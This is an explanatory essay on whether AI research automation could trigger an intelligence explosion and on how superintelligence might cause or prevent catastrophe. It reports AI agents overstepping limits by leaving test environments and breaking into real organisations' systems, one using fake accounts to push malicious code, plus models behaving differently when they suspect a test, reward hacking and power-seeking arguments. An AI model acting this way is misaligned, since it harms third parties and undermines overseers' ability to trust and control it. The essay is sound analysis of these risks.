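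Nobody knows whether the experiments have to grow. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a larger workforce might learn to do so more often or design experiments that reveal more. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude in the past without obviously halting progress, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic formulas. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

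### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The simple equation assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, that part can limit how fast the rest goes. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks instantly and people must do the other 10%. A company can move all its human researchers onto the tasks that need people, which gives each of those tasks ten times as many researchers. If every task is indispensable, research then goes ten times as fast, and adding more AI will not speed it up further.

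The limit is higher if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for slow work on others. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption, it is about 370 times the original speed when AI can do 90% of the tasks, but only about six times when AI can do half. The last few tasks to be automated therefore matter a great deal, and there is little evidence about which tasks they will be. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Choosing what to investigate may not be the last task to be automated. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was more accurate than experts at predicting which ideas would work.

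Tadepalli uses these limits to show that gains in capability and efficiency cannot replace one another. Capability means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency means how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, companies get more and more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, but the other tasks still go only as fast as people can do them.

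Improving capability alone would also fail, though the reason is less obvious. A company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers. If its AI learns to do every task, the company has the equivalent of at most 11,000 researchers, because it has to spread the same chips over more tasks. That would be a large gain, but the workforce would then stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow down again.

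This result is narrower than it sounds, because Tadepalli counts any improvement in how well AI does a task as a gain in efficiency. That would include an AI suddenly becoming far better than any person at choosing research directions. Some forecasters expect superhuman research judgement of this kind to drive an explosion, and Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves this possibility out.

To find out whether both kinds of gain are fast enough, Tadepalli compared each with the growth of research staff. The amount of AI work that a unit of computing power can do has recently grown about 2.5 times a year, and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4 times. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns are

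0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

To measure capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling should let AI take over roughly 60% of the work that only people could do before. Adjusted for the progress that came from extra computing power, the returns are about 3.45, far above the level required for an intelligence explosion.

Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and its returns are almost exactly at the threshold for an explosion. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and 49% produced an explosion. The simulations drew on weak historical data and ignored the computing power needed for experiments, so this share is not the probability of an explosion. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the results. The study behind Tadepalli's main estimate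 of that rate gives a range from 1.5 to almost 7 times a year. The low end would put the returns at 0.5 and the high end at 2.2.

### Training time, energy and money

If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. A leading model's main training run can take three months or more. Unless runs got shorter, efficiency would have to increase about 100-fold, or six to seven doublings, between one model and the next.

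Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that training runs and experiments could get progressively shorter, since better algorithms have made them more efficient in the past. By the time progress was ten times as fast, training efficiency would have risen about 360-fold, and developers could repeat a three-month run in about six hours. But this would only reproduce the old model, and so far developers have generally used such savings to train more capable models instead of finishing sooner. They could also keep improving one model after its main training run. This takes much less time than the run itself, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far it can go.

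Energy and money are less of an obstacle to a software-driven explosion, which by definition needs no new hardware. They still matter because recent progress has depended on rapidly growing budgets. AI companies are already investing more, relative to the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, so this growth cannot continue for long.

If computing power stopped growing, software would have to make up the difference. Tadepalli cites an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that it accounts for half of recent AI progress. If the 46% estimate is right, a freeze on computing power would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from 131 days to about 285. AI would then have to make software research about 2.2 times as fast to restore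 the present pace.

AI could help design better chips and automate the factories that make them, which would relax the limit on hardware. But factories, data centres and power stations take years to build, so any feedback through hardware would be much slower than feedback through software.

### Work that people cannot judge

AI research is easier to check than most research. If an AI proposes a faster training method, its developers can time it. But they measure software efficiency on fixed sets of tests, and a system can improve on the tests without improving as much at research.

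There are signs that this already happens. Whitfill and others reported in 2026 that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass a standard coding test. In the growth equation, R would then grow more slowly than A. If each doubling of measured efficiency brought only 0.6 of a doubling in real research effort, r would have to exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, for progress to accelerate.

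Evaluating research could become a worse bottleneck once AI surpasses its developers, because they could no longer tell good research from bad by reading it. AI might then continue to speed up its own improvement only where results are easy to measure, such as in reducing the cost of training. No study has estimated the size of this bottleneck.

### How much AI research is automated

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. At the second-highest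 level, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at the highest level it does the task without human involvement.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

The index measures who does the work, but the growth equation depends on how fast the work goes. Anthropic weighted the tasks by staff time, so if Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct it. Claude's ratings of its own work may also be wrong, and outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic has published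 neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings.

The amount of code AI writes is also a poor measure of research progress. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, gives several reasons why the amount of code overstates progress. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It also lets people write minor programs extremely quickly that they would never have bothered with before. Some researchers may write code that contributes nothing to their research because they enjoy working with AI. And if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI has not sped up that work, even instant coding could at most double their useful output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree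 with his analysis.

It is also unclear how much faster researchers have to work for AI progress to double in speed. Kwa guesses about 3.5 times. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts this at about 40 times and suggests five instead. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, researchers would have to work eight times as fast. Companies with excellent data on their employees' productivity could therefore still disagree about how much AI is speeding up progress, because they disagree about how much progress depends on computing power.

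Surveys of staff do not settle the matter. METR (May 2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on one, and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's difficulty in judging such effects. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

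By November, METR had examined a large amount of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Chan and colleagues similarly judge that the gains from AI are still too small for progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point.

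According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from public view the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence was also open to several interpretations. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, which would probably also interest competitors.

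## Superintelligence as a cause of catastrophe

A machine that outperformed tens of thousands of experts could spend all its time answering questions about protein folding and harm nobody. For a catastrophe to follow, something else has to go wrong. The machine might pursue aims that people do not share, its owners might use it to do harm, or the world might change too fast for anyone to keep order. Philosophers have concentrated on the machine's aims, and on the worry that an AI with the wrong aims would try to take power from people.

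Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this worry, which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. It comes down to four premises:

1. An AI can be extremely capable and still have aims that people would reject.
2. Resources and survival help with most aims, so such an AI would tend to seek power.
3. A capable enough AI would get power, at a disastrous cost to people.
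4. People would build and deploy such an AI anyway.

An AI has an aim, in this sense, if it steers towards some outcome and works around obstacles. It does not have to be conscious. The argument also requires the AI to be skilled at tasks that help it gain power, such as persuasion, hacking, investing or designing weapons. It does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, so Müller's objection that intelligence has no single scale does not affect it.

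People who accept all four premises differ in how confident they are in them. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not as proof.

### Whether intelligence brings good aims

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the best means to an end, and that skill does not depend on what the end is. For example, an accountant could use the same skill to find lawful savings or to hide a fraud.

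Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence of this kind, but argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. Such an AI would look for rational and ethical coherence, and might abandon a monstrous goal on reflection. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. If humans with general intelligence so often have dangerous goals, it is hard to see why machines could not.

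This reply is enough to defend the thesis, but the thesis is only that a superintelligence *could* have terrible aims. Developers will try to train good aims into their systems, so the argument also has to show how the attempt might fail.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results and adjust it accordingly, can fail in two ways. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One system was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but its designers rewarded it for points, so it steered in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal even when developers reward the right thing. Another system, trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, learned to pick up shields for protection. When researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept wasting time on shields.

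A superintelligence would understand that its developers had wanted the boat to win. But the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that understanding what people want is different from doing it. He compares AI with corporations, which keep finding loopholes in laws.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies arguments about AI risk, doubts that the resulting errors would be large enough to matter. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace points out that people's values already differ, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than a future run by somebody else. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is "fragile". If an AI's values left out boredom, for example, the best possible future by those values might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this with drawing a face without a nose, which a child drawing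 from memory might do but image models trained on photographs hardly ever do. By this argument, an AI that learned values as well as those models learn faces would not leave out boredom.

That is a good objection to the older picture, in which programmers would write a list of human values, but it is weaker for a machine that acts in situations unlike any in its training. People ask an image model for more faces like the ones it has seen, but nobody has examples of how to govern a world with superintelligence in it, and a slight misunderstanding could turn out like the shields. Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act. Its real values could be almost anything. Nobody can yet say how close an AI's values have to be to human ones, or how close training gets them.

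### Why an AI would seek power

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and improving oneself, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers, and it could prove nothing once it was switched off.

Even aims that look compatible can conflict. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if there is not enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the other's supply.

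Some items on the list are better supported than others. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling the improved version's goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several of the proposed goals and found some plausible and others not. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected more generally that future systems will have particular goals, shaped by their developers, training data and technical limits, so what would be useful for *most possible* goals may not matter much. Bales and colleagues think both sides should heed this objection, because Gallow's negative results also assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires.

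Companies mostly want AI to pursue limited goals. Somebody who cares only about winning a timed game of chess does not leave the board to make a fortune. Grace suggests that many AI systems may be like this, and that many others may work towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. For example, an AI could help make Walmart more profitable by forecasting demand and negotiating with suppliers, without ever considering manipulating everybody's brains. Employers generally prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from AI.

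Theorists have replied that inconsistent systems would be under pressure to become more single-minded. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. They argue that an advanced AI would not let others exploit it like this, so it would end up with consistent preferences and pursue them systematically. Several philosophers, including Bales, have since argued that avoiding exploitation is less closely connected to maximising anything than this argument suggests.

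A better reply is that developers will want AI systems with goals. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on power-seeking AI, argues that such systems are well suited to complicated tasks, so developers will build them on purpose, or training will produce them anyway. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that developers could and should build advanced AI without such goals. Developers may be able to, but by 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that work for hours without help, and OpenAI had run thousands of them on one mathematical problem for days.

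Still, an agent with a hundred-hour task has a reason to want more computing power for those hundred hours, not to take over a country. The second premise is convincing as a prediction that agents will sometimes take access and resources they should not have, but much less so as a prediction that they will want unlimited power.

### Whether an AI could get power

Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI systems might become powerful. They might be so capable that they outwit people in politics, finance or war. They might be so numerous that their combined efforts make them powerful, even if no single system is exceptional. Or people might hand power to them, as an army would if it let AI control its drones.

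An AI with that much power could do terrible damage without hating anyone. It might disempower people to stop them from interfering, or take over the land, energy and industry they need to live.

Grace objects that people's power comes from knowledge and institutions that millions of people built up over generations, not from intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Greater intelligence also does not reliably bring control, since elephants, for example, do not control gnats. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, probably the cleverest of them, working on it. Grace therefore does not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to build better weapons by itself.

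This objection is strong against an AI slightly better than the best human. It is much weaker against a superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define one, which would rival the whole Manhattan Project rather than a single scientist such as von Neumann. Grace allows for such a "society-scale entity" and guesses that AI systems would beat people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence therefore matters more to this premise than to any of the others.

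Even a superintelligence would have limits. It could not predict the weather far ahead, because small errors grow too quickly. Its ability to persuade may also be quite limited if people learn to resist each new technique, as Grace expects them to do with better advertising. Settling famous conjectures does not show that a system could persuade a general to stage a coup. People would also have their own AI tools to restrain it, though these would be little help if they shared its faults.

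### Why people would deploy it

Companies have good reasons not to release something that might kill their customers. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others argue that people design AI, choose its characteristics, and can regulate it. Grace adds that employers who cannot tell what goals an AI has will often prefer a person or a simpler program for jobs where trust is important.

These incentives are real, but they work only if developers can see the danger. Bales and colleagues give three reasons developers might go ahead anyway. Some people will not believe the warnings, just as some are unconcerned about climate change. Competing companies and governments may cut corners on safety. And an AI might behave well during development and become dangerous only in use, so even careful developers would have no warning.

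Developers already release models that they believe would be dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities to cause serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity. The company released Fable 5 with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. This was a reasonable compromise for a system of that ability, but it shows that a company can recognise a hazard and still decide that the benefits justify the release.

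A developer can also use an AI without releasing it. Companies use their newest systems internally first, often for AI research, and outsiders may not know. The premise then requires only that a company let a promising model work on the company's own computers, which the leading developers do routinely.

### Agents that left their test environments

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of the environments where companies were testing them and into other people's systems. In the largest, about 1,200 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face.

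Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in the company's own models, on a smaller scale. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 test records, but missed the fourth, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Such incidents were therefore very rare, but the company took months to notice some of them.

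The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

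Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the situation in simulation to test whether confusion explains this behaviour. If a model sincerely believes that nobody real is involved, breaking into a system is no worse than shooting someone in a video game. Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

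The incidents support some of the four premises better than others. An agent whose only aim was to retrieve one piece of data looked for access nobody had given it, so even a small, short-term aim can lead to modest power-seeking. Developers also deployed these systems without knowing they would behave this way. But none of the agents is known to have wanted power for anything beyond its task, and none kept any. The incidents are evidence of how these systems behave, but they provide little evidence about whether a more capable system could defeat a determined effort to stop it.

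Anthropic responded by raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Better results, and models that notice tests

Newer models have done much better. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened test environment, and the model used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios. Mythos 5 had done so in 39%, and Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, in 3.3% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company kept its risk rating at "low", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of such assessments, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

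A fall from 39% to 3.1% is large enough to matter, provided that the model would behave the same way outside a test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good results won't carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its conduct in real use harder to predict.

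cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looked at how common this awareness is. Anthropic's investigators had examined the model's internal activity during a broad set of behavioural tests. In 43% of the records, they found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. Three earlier models had scored between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

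As a rough calculation, suppose that Mythos 5.2 is no better than Mythos 5, and breaks out in 39% of the scenarios it takes to be real but in none that it recognises as tests. It would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests to produce the observed break-out rate of 3.1%. If it recognised only 43%, the break-out rate would still be about 22%, so test awareness at that level could not explain the whole improvement. However, the 43% comes from different tests, and Mythos 5.2 could recognise the break-out scenarios much more often.

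Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had convinced itself that they were simulated. The belief may make a model behave well because someone is grading it, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and a single average could hide both effects.

According to XenoSpectrum, the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. The two explanations, which could both be true, are that training has improved and that the models are better at recognising tests. The results are reassuring about how the models behave in tests, but somewhat less so about how they behave elsewhere.

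### Harm by the people in control

Perfect obedience would solve the problem of misaligned AI, but people could still instruct the AI to cause harm. In a list of questions for experts, Bengio asks separately whether someone would deliberately instruct a superhuman AI to do something catastrophic, and whether someone would instruct it so carelessly that it became dangerous by itself.

The danger of a technology depends partly on how many people can use it. Only a few governments have nuclear weapons, because the materials are hard to get and the states that have them guard them closely. But anyone can type a request to an AI in ordinary language. Most people don't want to cause a disaster, but if a system is powerful enough, one person who does may be enough to cause one. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, somebody set up a program called ChaosGPT as a joke and told it to destroy humanity, which it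 was not remotely able to do.

Developers try to keep dangerous abilities away from most users. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests. This skill can help both defenders, who repair the flaws they find, and attackers, who exploit them.

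In biology the abilities are more mixed. Mythos 5.2 speeds up people who know what they are doing but does not yet replace their judgement. Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete research tasks with the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without it, up from an estimated 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which details mattered.

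A government or company could do more harm than any lone attacker. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks on power within and between states work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. A state with a small lead in military research might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive. A few people with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade or threaten key decision-makers.

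Would-be dictators have always needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to fire and clerks have to process the orders, and if enough of them refuse, the dictator may fail. If AI did these jobs, whoever controlled it would need far fewer willing people. An AI that always obeyed its owner would never refuse, so success in alignment, in the narrow sense of obedience to the owner, could increase the danger. Developers could train AI to put the law above its owner's orders, but someone would have to check that the owner had not changed the training.

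Fear of such a seizure of power could also cause a disaster. A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may threaten or attack that rival first. A war could start this way even if nobody could build superintelligence, because the country's leaders would only need to believe it was close.

### Change that outruns institutions

Rapid progress would be risky even if every AI followed instructions and nobody wanted to cause a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion would bring many dangers forward at once, including cyberattacks, engineered diseases and mass unemployment, and leave less time to prepare for each.

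AI speeds up some threats more than the defences against them. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Suppose designing either takes a year, and making and distributing the vaccine takes another. If AI cuts the design time to a week, the virus is ready about fifty times sooner, but the vaccine reaches people only about twice as soon. The speed-ups are closer to equal in cybersecurity, because software can carry out both attacks and repairs, though organisations may be slow to install the repairs.

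Automating AI research could also weaken human oversight. As AI takes over the work, developers lose the chance to notice mistakes and, in time, the expertise to recognise them. Other AI systems could do the checking, but Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system that helped to train its successor could pass on its faults or deliberately introduce new ones. Some systems might escape their developers' computers and keep running where nobody could easily shut them down.

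None of this is certain. Chan and colleagues note that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could make other technology change more slowly than software. Rivals might catch up quickly enough to preserve a balance of power. AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions respond.

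### Which dangers require superintelligence

Bales and colleagues treat the power-seeking argument and the case for an intelligence explosion separately, although writers often treat them as one. An explosion is one reason to expect extremely capable systems, but such systems could also arrive slowly, or a huge number of less capable ones could do the same damage. An explosion would not be a catastrophe if it produced well-behaved systems controlled by responsible people. Agreeing with Thorstad about self-improvement therefore does not answer the power-seeking argument, and anyone who expects an explosion still has to defend that argument's four premises.

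The arguments connect in two places. A misaligned AI might start an intelligence explosion by improving itself to gain power, or people might start one and end up with a misaligned superintelligence. Salib's point that an AI might fear its own successors applies only to the first case, because it gives people no reason to stop.

Of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, misuse depends least on superintelligence. Bengio observes that a virus could destroy humanity without having any intelligence, so an AI that helped someone make one would not have to be better than people at everything. It would not need a body either, since it could pay people to do the physical work or deceive them into doing it, and any criminals it hired might never find out who they were working for.

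Seizing power within a country may not require superintelligence either. An obedient workforce of millions of human-level AI systems could replace many of the officials, analysts and police a government depends on. Dominating a rival great power is harder, because the rival would have its own human-level systems, and a lasting advantage would probably require more capable ones. Millions of AI researchers, none cleverer than the people they replaced, could also make science several times faster, and institutions could fall behind.

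A takeover by misaligned AI is the danger that depends most on superintelligence, though not completely. Human-level systems could cooperate in very large numbers, and the OpenAI agents showed that copies can coordinate without permission. But people would have a better chance against human-level systems, because human experts could still follow at least samples of their reasoning, and societies have long experience of catching human conspiracies. Both advantages would largely disappear against a system that outperformed whole research fields.

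If engineers could build human-level AI but nothing better, the risk of catastrophe would be lower, and the worst outcomes, such as human extinction caused by AI, would be much less likely. Much of the danger from misuse, tyranny and disorder would remain. The reason superintelligence fails to appear also matters. A technical limit would prevent some of these risks, but a war that destroyed the chip factories would probably be a global catastrophe itself, as Bales and colleagues point out.

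## Superintelligence as a protection against catastrophe

The abilities that would make a hostile superintelligence dangerous would also make a friendly one useful. Yudkowsky argued both points in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence with molecular nanotechnology, tools that build things by placing individual molecules. With the wrong aims, it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system without regard for the people in it. A "Friendly AI", his term for one that chooses not to harm humanity, could use the same tools to solve almost any problem solvable by creative thinking or rearranging matter. He warned readers not to set their hopes too low. Curing cancer is a popular goal, but a superintelligence might make cells programmable, which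 would also deal with diabetes and obesity. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) added that people who think of AI as a bookish genius underestimate both the good and the harm it could do.

Yudkowsky also thought that humanity would need such help to survive for long. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in a thousand each year. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and for ten thousand years it is about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to stay below about 1 in 1.4 million. Yudkowsky doubted that human institutions could ever be that careful. He saw smarter-than-human intelligence as the way out of this dangerous period, but also as probably the greatest single danger in it. His reasoning assumes that people could not make the world permanently safer by other means.

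The two halves of the claim are also not quite symmetrical, because a hostile AI could act without anyone's permission, while a friendly one would presumably respect people's choices. Even if a friendly AI could seize every nuclear weapon on Earth, governments could hardly distinguish this from the takeover they feared. Until it had nanotechnology, it would also have to work through ordinary factories.

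Some people who expect superintelligence go beyond Yudkowsky's claim and conclude that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because an aligned superintelligence would solve all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this the "all or nothing" view and reject it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, makes the more basic complaint that enthusiasts hardly ever explain how superhuman abilities would solve humanity's main problems. The chapter also criticizes the idea of a machine with the greatest possible intelligence, but this is less relevant, because a system could fall far short of that and still outperform any group of experts. The demand for an explanation is fair, though, and the answer varies greatly between hazards.

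### An engineered pandemic

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infected. Without large defensive preparations, a single release could kill most people on Earth.

A superintelligence could most obviously help in a pandemic by designing a vaccine, though design is already the quick part. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time. A superintelligence might shorten the trials by predicting which vaccines were safe, if regulators believed its predictions, and it could design better factories. But as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies itself,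 while people have to make and deliver every dose of vaccine. If 100 infections doubled every three days, there would be more than 100 million after two months.

Defences that work against any pathogen avoid this race, because people can install them in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills airborne germs, along with stocks of advanced protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and lamps and masks prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. A superintelligence might make the lamps cheaper, but the main obstacle to installing them is a lack of funding.

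Extra knowledge would help more with prevention and detection. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences, and a superintelligence might recognise a dangerous sequence that nobody had seen before. It might also detect a new pathogen from traces in sewage. Both measures depend on cooperation, since an attacker will buy from a company that does not check orders, and a government that fears trade restrictions may hide an outbreak.

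During a severe pandemic and the recovery from it, robots could keep farms, power stations and water supplies running while people stayed at home. This could save many lives, but only if someone had already built enough robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once robots can replace human labour in factories, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. Superintelligence could therefore eventually relieve a shortage of factories, but probably not during an outbreak.

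### An asteroid

Superintelligence would add much less to the defence against asteroids. Astronomers have already found more than nine in ten of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. With enough warning, the push can be tiny. On a simple calculation that ignores the curve of the orbit, changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second moves it after ten years by

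0.02 m/s × 3.16 × 10^8 s ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 m,

or about 6,300 km, roughly the Earth's radius. With one year's warning, the push has to be ten times as large.

A superintelligence could find faint asteroids and comets in telescope images and plan missions to deflect them. Ordinary software already does much of this work, and finding the remaining asteroids mainly takes more telescopes. Superintelligence would be most useful against a large comet spotted only a year or so before impact, because engineers would have to design a new mission in weeks. They would still need rockets ready to launch. If the mission failed, survivors would have to grow food under skies darkened by dust. A superintelligence could help develop crops or artificial foods for these conditions, but governments would have to stockpile supplies and equipment before the impact.

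Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Yudkowsky's list of dangers that earlier humans did not face includes spaceships that could steer asteroids at the planet. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth only about once in half a million years, so a superintelligence that made powerful spacecraft cheap could easily increase the danger of an impact.

### Nuclear war

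*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) lists averting long-term nuclear risks among the possible benefits of smarter-than-human AI, but does not explain how such AI would do this. Governments already know how to dismantle nuclear weapons. They keep them because each government fears what the others would do if it disarmed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest some possible ways that advanced AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Rivals often fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both of them because each would have to reveal secrets, or because neither can prove that it will keep its word. AI delegates could share the secrets, work out a deal, report only its terms and forget everything else. New monitoring technology could verify that both sides were complying without exposing unrelated information. AI could also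 make countries much richer, and people tend to spend more on safety as their incomes rise.

These proposals address a lack of trust, which is closer to the real problem than a lack of weapons science. But each government would first have to trust the AI systems, including those its rival had helped to choose. Even better negotiators cannot produce an agreement if one government would rather keep the option of attacking. The main obstacles to preventing nuclear war are therefore a lack of consent and political will.

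A superintelligence might be better than people are at recognising false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. An AI that could check more kinds of evidence would make such errors less dangerous, unless commanders also used it to launch their own missiles sooner.

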